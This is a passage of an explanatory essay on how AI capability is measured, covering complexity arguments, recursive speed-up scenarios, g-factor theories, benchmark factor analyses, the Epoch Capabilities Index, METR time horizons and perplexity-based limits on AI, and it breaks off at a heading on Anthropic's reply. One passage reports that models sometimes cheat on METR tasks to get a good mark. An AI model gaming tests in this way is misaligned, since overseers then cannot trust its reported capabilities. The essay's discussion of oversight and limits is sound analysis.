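Two extra moves don't sound like much, and some critics have built an argument on figures of this kind. They argue that many important problems get steeply harder as they get larger, so even the most powerful AI will solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals and gain only slightly greater rewards, and in the long run it won't make much difference. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the writer Gwern, disputes almost every step of this argument.

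Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern perfect answers in the worst case, but a good answer in an ordinary case may be enough. An example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The number of possible routes rises very steeply as the number of cities grows. Yet by 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest one, which is close enough for delivering parcels.

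Two systems that face the same steep curve can also be at very different points on it. Complexity theory describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, and by design leaves out constant factors such as the speed of the machine. Specialised hardware and careful programming can easily make a difference of several orders of magnitude. A system that runs short of computing power may be able to buy or build more.

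Gwern mainly argues that small advantages can have large consequences. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen had a peak Elo rating of about 2,882, while Komodo, a leading program in 2016, had about 3,358. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent against Carlsen. If we ignore draws and treat this as its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Advantages also build up in long tasks where any mistake means failure. Someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without an error on 37 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent per step, the figure is 90 per cent.

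Brains may show the same pattern. Gwern puts a cat's neuron count at 760 million and a human's at 86 billion, 113 times as many. He sees clear signs that extra neurons bring animals diminishing returns in ability, yet humans, unlike cats, have reached the moon. This compares size rather than speed, and the brains differ in other ways, but it suggests that diminishing returns aren't necessarily negligible.

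The value of seeing one move further ahead depends on the game and the opponent. In chess, if you and your opponent used to see equally far ahead, seeing two moves further may now win you most of your games. In noughts and crosses, seeing further is worth nothing once you can see to the end of the game. Multiplying speed by a given factor adds roughly the same search depth each time, a regularity we can't claim for most proposed measures of intelligence. But the same gain in depth doesn't always bring the same gain in success.

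### Reaction times and longer answers

People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to react slightly faster, for example when pressing a button as soon as a light comes on. The correlation is modest, so reaction time is a poor substitute for a test score. Even a correlation of 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match, would leave 91 per cent of the variation in scores unexplained. Gwern notes that people's reaction times differ little in absolute terms, while their achievements differ enormously.

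The correlation between reaction speed and test scores comes from comparing different people, so we can't use it to work out how much better one person would do with a faster brain. Fast reactions and high scores might both come from something else, such as a healthy nervous system. If the test has a time limit, part of the correlation may arise because fast people finish more questions.

Computers allow a more direct test, because we can give the same program more computation and see what happens. Many current language models reason in writing before they answer, and users can choose how long they do it for. On hard mathematics questions, the same model usually scores higher when it reasons for longer. The simplest way to use extra computation is to let the model try again and again until a checker accepts an answer. If each try is independent, the chance of at least one success is easy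 to calculate:

| Chance of success on one try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, a thousand times more computation turns an occasional success into near certainty. It helps a little in the second row and does nothing in the third. Walsh thinks the fast-thinking dog belongs in the third row, but if Yampolskiy is right, it may belong in the second.

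The table also assumes that something can recognise a correct answer. A computer can check a proof or test a program, but an essay or a business plan is much harder to check. Without a checker, the model could give whichever answer it reaches most often. That works if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If it isn't, more tries make the model more likely to settle on a wrong answer.

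A model's score on a test depends on how much computation it uses, so we may be unable to rank two models until someone fixes how much each may use. Publishing the amount of computation alongside each score makes the scores comparable, but it means reporting two numbers instead of one.

### Doubling speed in half the time

The best-known argument for explosive growth in speed doesn't require minds to get any more intelligent. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set it out in 1985, and Hutter quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, in *Staring at the Singularity*. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and that AIs with human-level intelligence take over the research. After two years, they have doubled the speed of computers, including the ones they run on. They now do two years' work in one year, so the next doubling takes a year. The one after that takes six months, then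 three months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the AIs think 1,024 times faster than at the start, and less than 36 hours of the four years remain. Infinitely many more doublings would have to fit into that time. Physics almost certainly rules this out, as both Hutter and Yudkowsky say, but the AIs could become far faster before reaching a physical limit. Hutter remarks that Moore's law would then predict its own breakdown, through an enormous acceleration instead of the slowdown people usually expect.

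Moore's law describes doublings over calendar time, but the series needs each doubling to take two years of the researchers' own time, however fast they think. Past data can't show which measure is right, because human researchers have always thought at the same speed, so a year of their time has always been a calendar year. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky argues that what we know about causes favours the researchers' time, because their work produces the chips.

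Yudkowsky adds that this isn't happening merely because chip designers use computers. If someone gave Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, locked so that the engineers couldn't copy the design, he would expect the next doubling to take perhaps 17 months instead of 18. A reader objected that engineers need powerful computers to simulate new chips, and Yudkowsky answered that they could join many older ones together. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, six doublings would make them work 64 times faster.

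For the series to hold, though, everything the researchers depend on has to speed up with them. Yudkowsky assumes they have faster and faster robots, so they can build factories and run experiments as fast as they think. He doesn't consider this realistic, and uses the example only to show how strong feedback changes the shape of a growth curve. He also says the example avoids the difficult part of the problem, because the minds in it get faster but not smarter.

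The result also depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of speed takes twice as much work as the last, so the first takes two years of the researchers' time, the second four and the third eight. Since the researchers also think twice as fast after each doubling, every doubling takes two calendar years, and speed grows no faster than under the original Moore's law.

Waiting has a less drastic effect. Suppose each doubling still takes the same amount of work, but a tenth of the original two years is waiting time that nobody can shorten. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes 1.1 years and the third takes about eight months. Ten doublings now take 5.6 years instead of just under four, and twenty take 7.6. By then the thinking takes almost no time, so computers double in speed about every ten weeks, which is how long researchers wait for their experiments.

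## The general factor in test scores of people and AI models

Speed is easy to measure, but it doesn't determine which problems a mind can solve. Psychologists instead start with the problems people can solve and look for a quantity that could explain the results. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single general intelligence, or g, contributes to performance on all of them.

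### Extracting a factor

Two sets of scores have a correlation of 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they show no tendency to rise and fall together. Suppose a large group of people takes tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles. Vocabulary correlates with arithmetic at 0.56 and with puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic correlates with puzzles at 0.42.

In Spearman's model, each score is a mixture of g and something specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with g. Because the tests have only g in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings:

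vocabulary loading × arithmetic loading = 0.56

vocabulary loading × puzzle loading = 0.48

arithmetic loading × puzzle loading = 0.42

If we multiply the first two lines and divide by the third, only the square of the vocabulary loading is left:

0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64

So vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, which makes the other two loadings 0.7 and 0.6. Squaring a loading gives the share of the test's variance, or spread in scores, that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64, 49 and 36 per cent, or about 50 per cent on average.

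We need at least four tests to check the model, because some set of three loadings will fit almost any three positive correlations. Suppose the fourth is a memory test that correlates with vocabulary at 0.40. Its loading must then be 0.5, and the model predicts correlations of 0.35 with arithmetic and 0.30 with puzzles. If the correlation with puzzles turned out to be 0.60, perhaps because both tests involve picturing shapes, we would need another factor. Real test results usually require more than one factor. The psychologist John Carroll, who surveyed decades of these studies, arranged human abilities in a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

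Many researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that accounts for the most variance. It tends to give a higher figure because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test. For the three tests above, it gives 66 per cent instead of 50. According to David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in people's scores on a set of mental tests.

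A person's g can then be estimated from a weighted sum of their test scores. Zero is the average of the group that took the tests, and the unit is the group's standard deviation. IQ tests set the average to 100 and the standard deviation to 15, but a score still describes a person's position in a population. Someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, and if everyone improved by the same amount, a test restandardised on the new population would show no change.

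### One factor without one cause

In 1916 another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that tests can correlate in this way without any general ability. For example, the mind might contain 10,000 small elements, which he called bonds. The strength of each would vary from person to person, independently of the others, and a test score would be the total strength of the bonds that the test uses. Vocabulary might use 6,400 of them, arithmetic 4,900 and puzzles 3,600, all picked at random.

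Vocabulary and arithmetic will then have about 3,136 bonds in common, since 64 per cent of 4,900 is 3,136. If all bonds vary equally, the correlation between the two tests is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of their totals:

3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56

The other two correlations are 0.48 and 0.42. These are the same correlations we started with, so factor analysis finds the same loadings as before, even though nothing in this mind corresponds to g. Vocabulary has the highest loading only because it uses the most bonds.

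Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in 2006. In their model, abilities start out independent and help each other grow. For instance, a child who knows more words can follow more explanations and so gets better at reasoning, which makes new words easier to work out. In a simple version with two abilities, each one settles at its own natural limit plus 0.3 times the level of the other. A child with limits of 10 for both vocabulary and reasoning ends up with 14.3 for both. A second child, with limits of 15 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning, ends up with 19.8 and 15.9, and so reasons better than the first only because of a higher limit for vocabulary. If the limits vary equally and independently across children, the final abilities correlate at 0.55.

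Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway put forward in 2016, is closer to Thomson's account, except that some processes matter far more than others. Most tests require people to hold information in mind and ignore distractions, and also to use skills specific to the test. The widely used processes can act as bottlenecks. Someone who loses track of half the questions can't answer more than half of them correctly by reasoning, however large their vocabulary. A weakness in attention therefore lowers scores on many tests, which makes the scores correlate.

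The theories differ on how improving one ability would affect others. If g is a single cause, then increasing it should raise every score, with the largest gains on tests with the highest loadings. Strengthening a few of Thomson's bonds would raise scores only on the tests that use them. In the mutualism model, vocabulary lessons eventually improve reasoning too. Self-improvement by a machine would require knowing which theory is true of its abilities, and we can't find that out from the correlations alone.

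### The case for a real g

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern in test scores, from psychological g, a single property of the mind that causes the pattern. The rival theories explain the pattern without any such property. Spearman thought psychological g might be mental energy, while the psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested processing speed or the efficiency of the nervous system. Jensen's proposal would fit the modest link between reaction times and test scores. Others identify psychological g with a network that connects the frontal and parietal regions of the brain.

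They also point out that g hardly depends on which tests people take. Krakauer cites research in which separately designed sets of tests gave g scores that correlated above 0.95. This might suggest that g is more than a by-product of somebody's choice of questions, but Thomson's model also predicts close agreement if the sets are large. If two sets each use a random 95 per cent of the bonds, their total scores correlate at 0.95.

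Useful predictions don't require a single cause, so the fact that g predicts job performance, education and health doesn't establish that g is one. The average age of a car's parts may predict how soon it will break down, but the average doesn't cause the breakdown. Researchers have also reported a general factor in mice, which is hard to explain by schooling or the habits of IQ test writers. This doesn't refute Thomson, because a mouse's brain could also contain many independent elements.

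For ranking people, it may not matter whether g causes test scores or only summarises them, because a score that is stable across tests and predicts how people do in life is useful either way. But increasing a mind's g can make it more intelligent only if g is a cause.

### A flight test for pigeons

Even if g is a real property of human brains, it only describes how people differ from each other. An ability that everyone shares has no variance, so it can't contribute to the factor. For example, all healthy adults can name a cup, so a test that asked them to do so would look useless as a measure of intelligence, even though it would separate people from chimpanzees.

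Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* by comparing IQ tests to an imaginary "Fly-Q" test for pigeons, which gives marks for wingspan and manoeuvrability. Healthy pigeons might do well at everything, so a factor analysis could find a single "flight factor" that ranks pigeons sensibly. An airliner has a huge wingspan but can't land on a windowsill, so its score would depend on the weight given to each measure. Engineers building an aeroplane need to understand lift, which works the same way for aeroplanes and birds. Yudkowsky also asks what anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund, and says that all the data on the economic value of IQ come from differences among humans.

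The hard part of a test designed for people can be different for machines. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted three psychological tests for language models. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses marks for looking again in boxes already known to be empty. The hard part for people was remembering, and the average score of 11 volunteers rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. The AI models always had a record of their moves, yet several scored close to zero on the hard version when the boxes appeared only in a picture. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it was also given a text description that added no information to the picture.

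In another test, the player has to complete a grid of patterns. People got 81 per cent right with pictures but only about 44 per cent with text versions, while the models generally did better with text. The groups of volunteers were small, and the picture score came from a different study. Still, questions ordered from easy to hard for people would be in the wrong order for these models, so we can't assume that a factor found in one applies to the other.

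### Factor analyses of AI models

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or software bugs to fix. Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and 12 benchmarks and found one factor that explained about 66 per cent of the variance in scores. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it seemed closer to acquired knowledge than to the ability to solve new problems.

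Later studies of newer models or harder benchmarks also find one large factor. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single general factor among 156 models on 10 standard benchmarks. Ryan Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) used 19 groups of difficult language and reasoning tasks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, analysed benchmarks introduced since 2023.

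| Study | AI models | Tests | Largest factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% of variance | 7% of variance |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | About half of variance | Borderline |
| Kearns | Models on a public leaderboard | 19 groups of tasks | 72% of shared variance | 16% of shared variance |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. Kearns counts only the variance that the tests share, so his figure is higher than it would be as a percentage of the total variance. The percentages also depend on the number of tests. With five unrelated tests, the largest component would still account for at least 20 per cent of the variance, and with 39 it might account for less than 3 per cent.

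Models score high on Epoch's second component if they are good at working through tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". It was barely larger than a component that random data might produce, but Epoch still takes it seriously because it matches what Anthropic seems to be trying to build.

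Krakauer suggests that the general factor has begun to split into more than one factor. On four of the benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80 per cent among seven models from the next six months. Among models released after that, many of which reason at length before answering, it explained 64 per cent. This last group included only four models, which Krakauer admits is too few to confirm a second factor. When he analyses all 22 models together, the general factor still explains 93 per cent.

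He also looks at what remains of the scores after removing the general factor. Seven of the ten correlations between his five benchmarks become negative, which he reads as specialisation hidden beneath general ability, but most of this effect is arithmetic. When all five benchmarks contribute about equally to the factor, each model's remaining scores add up to nearly zero, so a model that is above its own general level on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The pairs that stay positive are better evidence of specialisation. They include competition mathematics and advanced science questions, which correlate at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming, which correlate at 0.53.

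Kearns found that the number of large factors depends on the scale used for the scores. Percentage scores gave one dominant factor. He then adjusted the scores for guessing and converted them to the logarithms of the odds of success, which stretches differences near the top and bottom of the scale. The dominant factor split into two, with 41 and 37 per cent of the shared variance. The models' ranking on each group of tasks stayed the same.

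### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor analysis works best when every model has taken every test, but developers rarely run old benchmarks on new models, and old models score zero on many new benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by estimating the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and its first application, to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

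The method predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The result is an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, a model should score 73 per cent when its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88 per cent when it is two units above. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions fit the known scores as closely as possible.

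This lets us compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1. An old model scores 88 per cent on the first and 50 per cent on the second, so the second must be two units harder. A new model scores 73 per cent on the second, which puts its ability one unit above that benchmark's difficulty and three above the first's. We would expect it to score 95 per cent on the first benchmark, which it has not taken. In practice the scores never agree perfectly, so the computer finds the values that fit them best overall.

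The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5 had 161 in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. If Epoch had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 and GPT-5 at 100, Fable 5 would have had 155. So it is meaningless to say that Fable 5 is 7 per cent more capable than GPT-5.

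Differences between scores are meaningful, at least relative to each other. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart, which Epoch AI found was also the average gap in 2026 between the best closed models and the best models with downloadable weights. Epoch describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On any one benchmark, equal rises multiply the expected odds of success by the same factor, as with Elo ratings, but the factor differs between benchmarks.

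Equal steps have this meaning because of the choice of S-shaped curve. We could replace every ability *A* with *e*^*A* and redraw the curves to match, and the new version would predict the same scores and rank the models in the same order. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year, a straight line on their original scale. On the new scale, ability would grow by 73 per cent a year. Epoch warns that other things we care about may not be linear in ECI points. When it launched the index, for example, five more points went with roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete.

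The ranking of models is more reliable than the gaps between their scores, but it still depends on which benchmarks are used. Fable 5 was two points ahead of Opus 5 overall, but they tied at 161 on the version of the index that uses only software benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than their general ability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. They accept that one number can't fully describe a model, but used one to see how well the simplest version would work. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this version's predictions accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on average.

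A specialised model can get a low ECI and still be excellent at its speciality. A model's score can also be too high if its developer trained it to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch runs some of the tests itself so that developers can't simply choose which results to publish, but developers can still prepare their models for the tests.

### Where the single factor comes from

Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of AI models that different benchmarks give. For benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and programming, it is still 0.68. Benchmarks may correlate because newer models tend to be better at everything, just as schoolchildren with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older. Almost any test will put a model from 2025 above one from 2019, and Epoch cautions that the correlations are higher when the models span many years.

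Krakauer allowed for this by comparing each model's score with the score expected from its release date. The general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Kearns made a similar adjustment for size, measured by the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training. The average correlation between his groups of tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So release date and size each explain only part of the pattern.

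We may not want to remove the effect of size. Shoe size has no effect on vocabulary, but a model's size may really make it better at most things. If so, removing the effect of size also removes part of the general ability we wanted to measure. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the public leaderboard that Kearns used. They separated a general factor from factors specific to each benchmark. The general factor rose very consistently with size, while most of the specific factors hardly rose. An exception was the factor for a test of broad knowledge, where larger models did even better than their general ability would predict.

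Other changes had opposite effects on different abilities. Models trained to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor specific to instruction-following, but tended to score lower on the factor specific to a test of reasoning about long stories. This couldn't happen if there were only one ability to improve. Ranking the models by the general factor also changed the top of the leaderboard. Only one model from the top 1 per cent stayed there, although about 90 per cent remained in the top tenth.

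Hardy and colleagues had far fewer than 4,000 independent models to study, because many entries were modified copies or mixtures of the same few models. They tried to correct for this in their later calculations. They also found that the person or group who submitted a model accounted for about 9 per cent of the variance in scores, twice as much as the model's basic design. This probably reflects differences in training data and methods, but the leaderboard doesn't record these well enough to separate their effects.

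Shared training data could produce a general factor even if models have no general ability. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which cover subjects such as mathematics, computer code and history. A developer who collects more text on all these subjects gets a model that does better in all of them. Krakauer notes that developers also know the popular benchmarks and work to improve their models' scores on them, which has no close parallel in studies of human intelligence.

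Epoch calls the two possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would be similar in both worlds. Epoch thinks Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It finds stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data.

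One test would be to find an unusual task that no developer has trained for and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it. A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training two copies of a model, giving one of them extra mathematics, and checking whether that copy also got better at a very different task, such as interpreting poems. If it did, the gain couldn't come from extra practice with poems.

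The answer matters for self-improvement because in a deep world, a model with a higher ECI would usually be better at AI research too, and could use that skill to raise its successor's general ability. In a contingent world, two models with the same ECI could differ greatly in research ability, and "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for", as Epoch puts it. The next model's score would then depend heavily on how much data and computing power its developer could afford.

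## Task length and prediction accuracy as yardsticks for AI

Two yardsticks for current AI models use units that have meaning outside the yardstick itself, unlike points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured in hours of human work. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and we can convert it into bits. Researchers use both to track AI progress, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity to limit how far AI may exceed people.

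### Timing the experts

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), of the non-profit METR, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed human experts on tasks from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new, shorter ones. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the answers. One task, speeding up a Python program with a graphics processor, takes a specialist about eight hours, according to the blog emptysqua.re.

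The experts have about five years' experience on average and work as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by the experts who finish it. If one takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. None of the experts knows the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might be much quicker.

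METR then runs a model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The ECI uses a similar curve, but here the difficulty of a task is the logarithm of its human time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. For a model with a horizon of two hours, the curve might give these chances of success:

| Human time | Chance of success |
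|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

In this example, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. The model's 80 per cent horizon is only 30 minutes.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success can vary widely between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

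### From two hours to twelve

Bloom and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its list in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. That is 2.7 doublings in ten months, or one every 3.7 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

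Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Going from a two-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 6.4 doublings, which is nearly four years at seven months per doubling and just over two years at four months.

The estimates are very uncertain, though. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress even at the faster rate. METR doesn't have enough long tasks to narrow it. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the results can't show the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 per cent.

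Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February 2026 progress report. METR (2026) had already switched to a new set of tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. But when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer tasks, whose human times are estimates. Timing people on such tasks would be expensive, since three experts would need 600 hours in total to work on a single 200-hour task. But with estimates, the length of a task depends on somebody's judgement of how long people would take.

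### Human hours and machine hours

The hours in a 12-hour horizon describe how difficult a task is for humans, although people often take them to mean that a model can work on its own for that long. METR finds that models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program correctly in one go.

Anthropic makes the same distinction in a passage that Ftrain quotes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, but in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, 99.9 per cent of its turns lasted less than about 42 minutes. These figures also differ because users interrupt the model and it stops to ask them questions. On a computer twice as fast, the same model's turns would be shorter but its horizon would stay the same, unless it had been running out of time.

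A large amount of work doesn't count as a long task if it is easy to divide up. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. What METR means by a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### What a doubling is worth

If one model dominates another by a wide margin on METR's tasks, the time horizon never ranks it lower, but when two models are close, their ranking can depend on the success rate we choose. For example, one model might have a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours, with odds of success that halve each time task length doubles. Another might have a 50 per cent horizon of six hours, with odds that fall to a quarter with each doubling. The first model ranks higher at 50 per cent, but at 80 per cent its horizon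 is only two hours, while the second model's is three.

The choice of tasks matters even more. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Long tasks also tend to need more specialised knowledge than short ones, so length may not be the main reason a model fails them.

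An hour of human work is a real unit with a true zero, so one task can be twice as long as another, but a model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals, which we would need to say whether progress is exponential or slowing down.

The horizon shows why this is a problem. If any mistake ruins a task, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.5 per cent right has the same chance with 138 steps. The horizon doubles each time the error rate halves, so if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially. On a logarithmic scale, that growth would be a straight line.

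The horizon comes closer than most measures to predicting self-improvement, because many of METR's tasks involve the kind of programming that AI researchers do. But research also requires judgement about what to try next, which is hard to score automatically. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. A model's horizon alone also doesn't show how much AI is speeding up research. To estimate this at Anthropic, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

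### Training for the test

*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time. Getting one or two more right could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of these tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, and a developer can write or buy similar ones and train on them.

Developers might train a model on tasks similar to METR's even if they don't care about METR, since they can sell a model that is good at programming. Either way, the horizon would rise faster than the model's ability on tasks that nobody trains for. METR looks for runs in which a model cheated to get a good mark and has people review them, but this check doesn't cover practice on similar tasks, which isn't cheating.

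In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that models handle far shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts predicted. The length of task that models could complete at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, and METR found that models do much worse when people judge the quality of the whole result than when automatic checks score it. So the trend on METR's tasks can be real and still be a poor guide to when AI will do a month of somebody's job.

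### Surprise per token

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn*, uses the example of "The sky is". An untrained model might give "blue" a probability of 0.001 per cent, which is an improbability of 16.6 bits. If training raises the probability to 50 per cent, the improbability falls to one bit.

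Perplexity summarises this improbability over a whole text. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four tokens that actually come next. These correspond to 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, an average of 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. The model has done as well as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

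Researchers usually report log-perplexity, also called loss, which is the average improbability calculated with natural logarithms. In the example it is 2 × 0.693, or 1.39. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because it can use short codes for the tokens it expects. A thousand tokens take about 1,430 bits to store at a loss of 0.99, and about 1,100 bits at a loss of 0.76.

### OpenAI's proposal

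OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for perplexity as a shared measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's code that the models hadn't seen in training. The column of probabilities below converts his figures using natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki associates with this level |
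|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's abilities and later training mostly draws them out. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor what their models do. He doesn't suggest a number for the first limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the plan also doesn't say who would check whether a developer had met the conditions for crossing it.

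On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and described perplexity as "our closest approximation of model IQ". The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

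To set a limit relative to people, we need a way to place them on the same scale. Altman and Brockman don't explain how to do that with perplexity. We could ask programmers to guess the next token of OpenAI's code, but their scores would be a poor measure of their intelligence. Any comparison with humans would have to come from the other evaluations that Altman and Brockman want to use alongside perplexity.

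### Anthropic's reply

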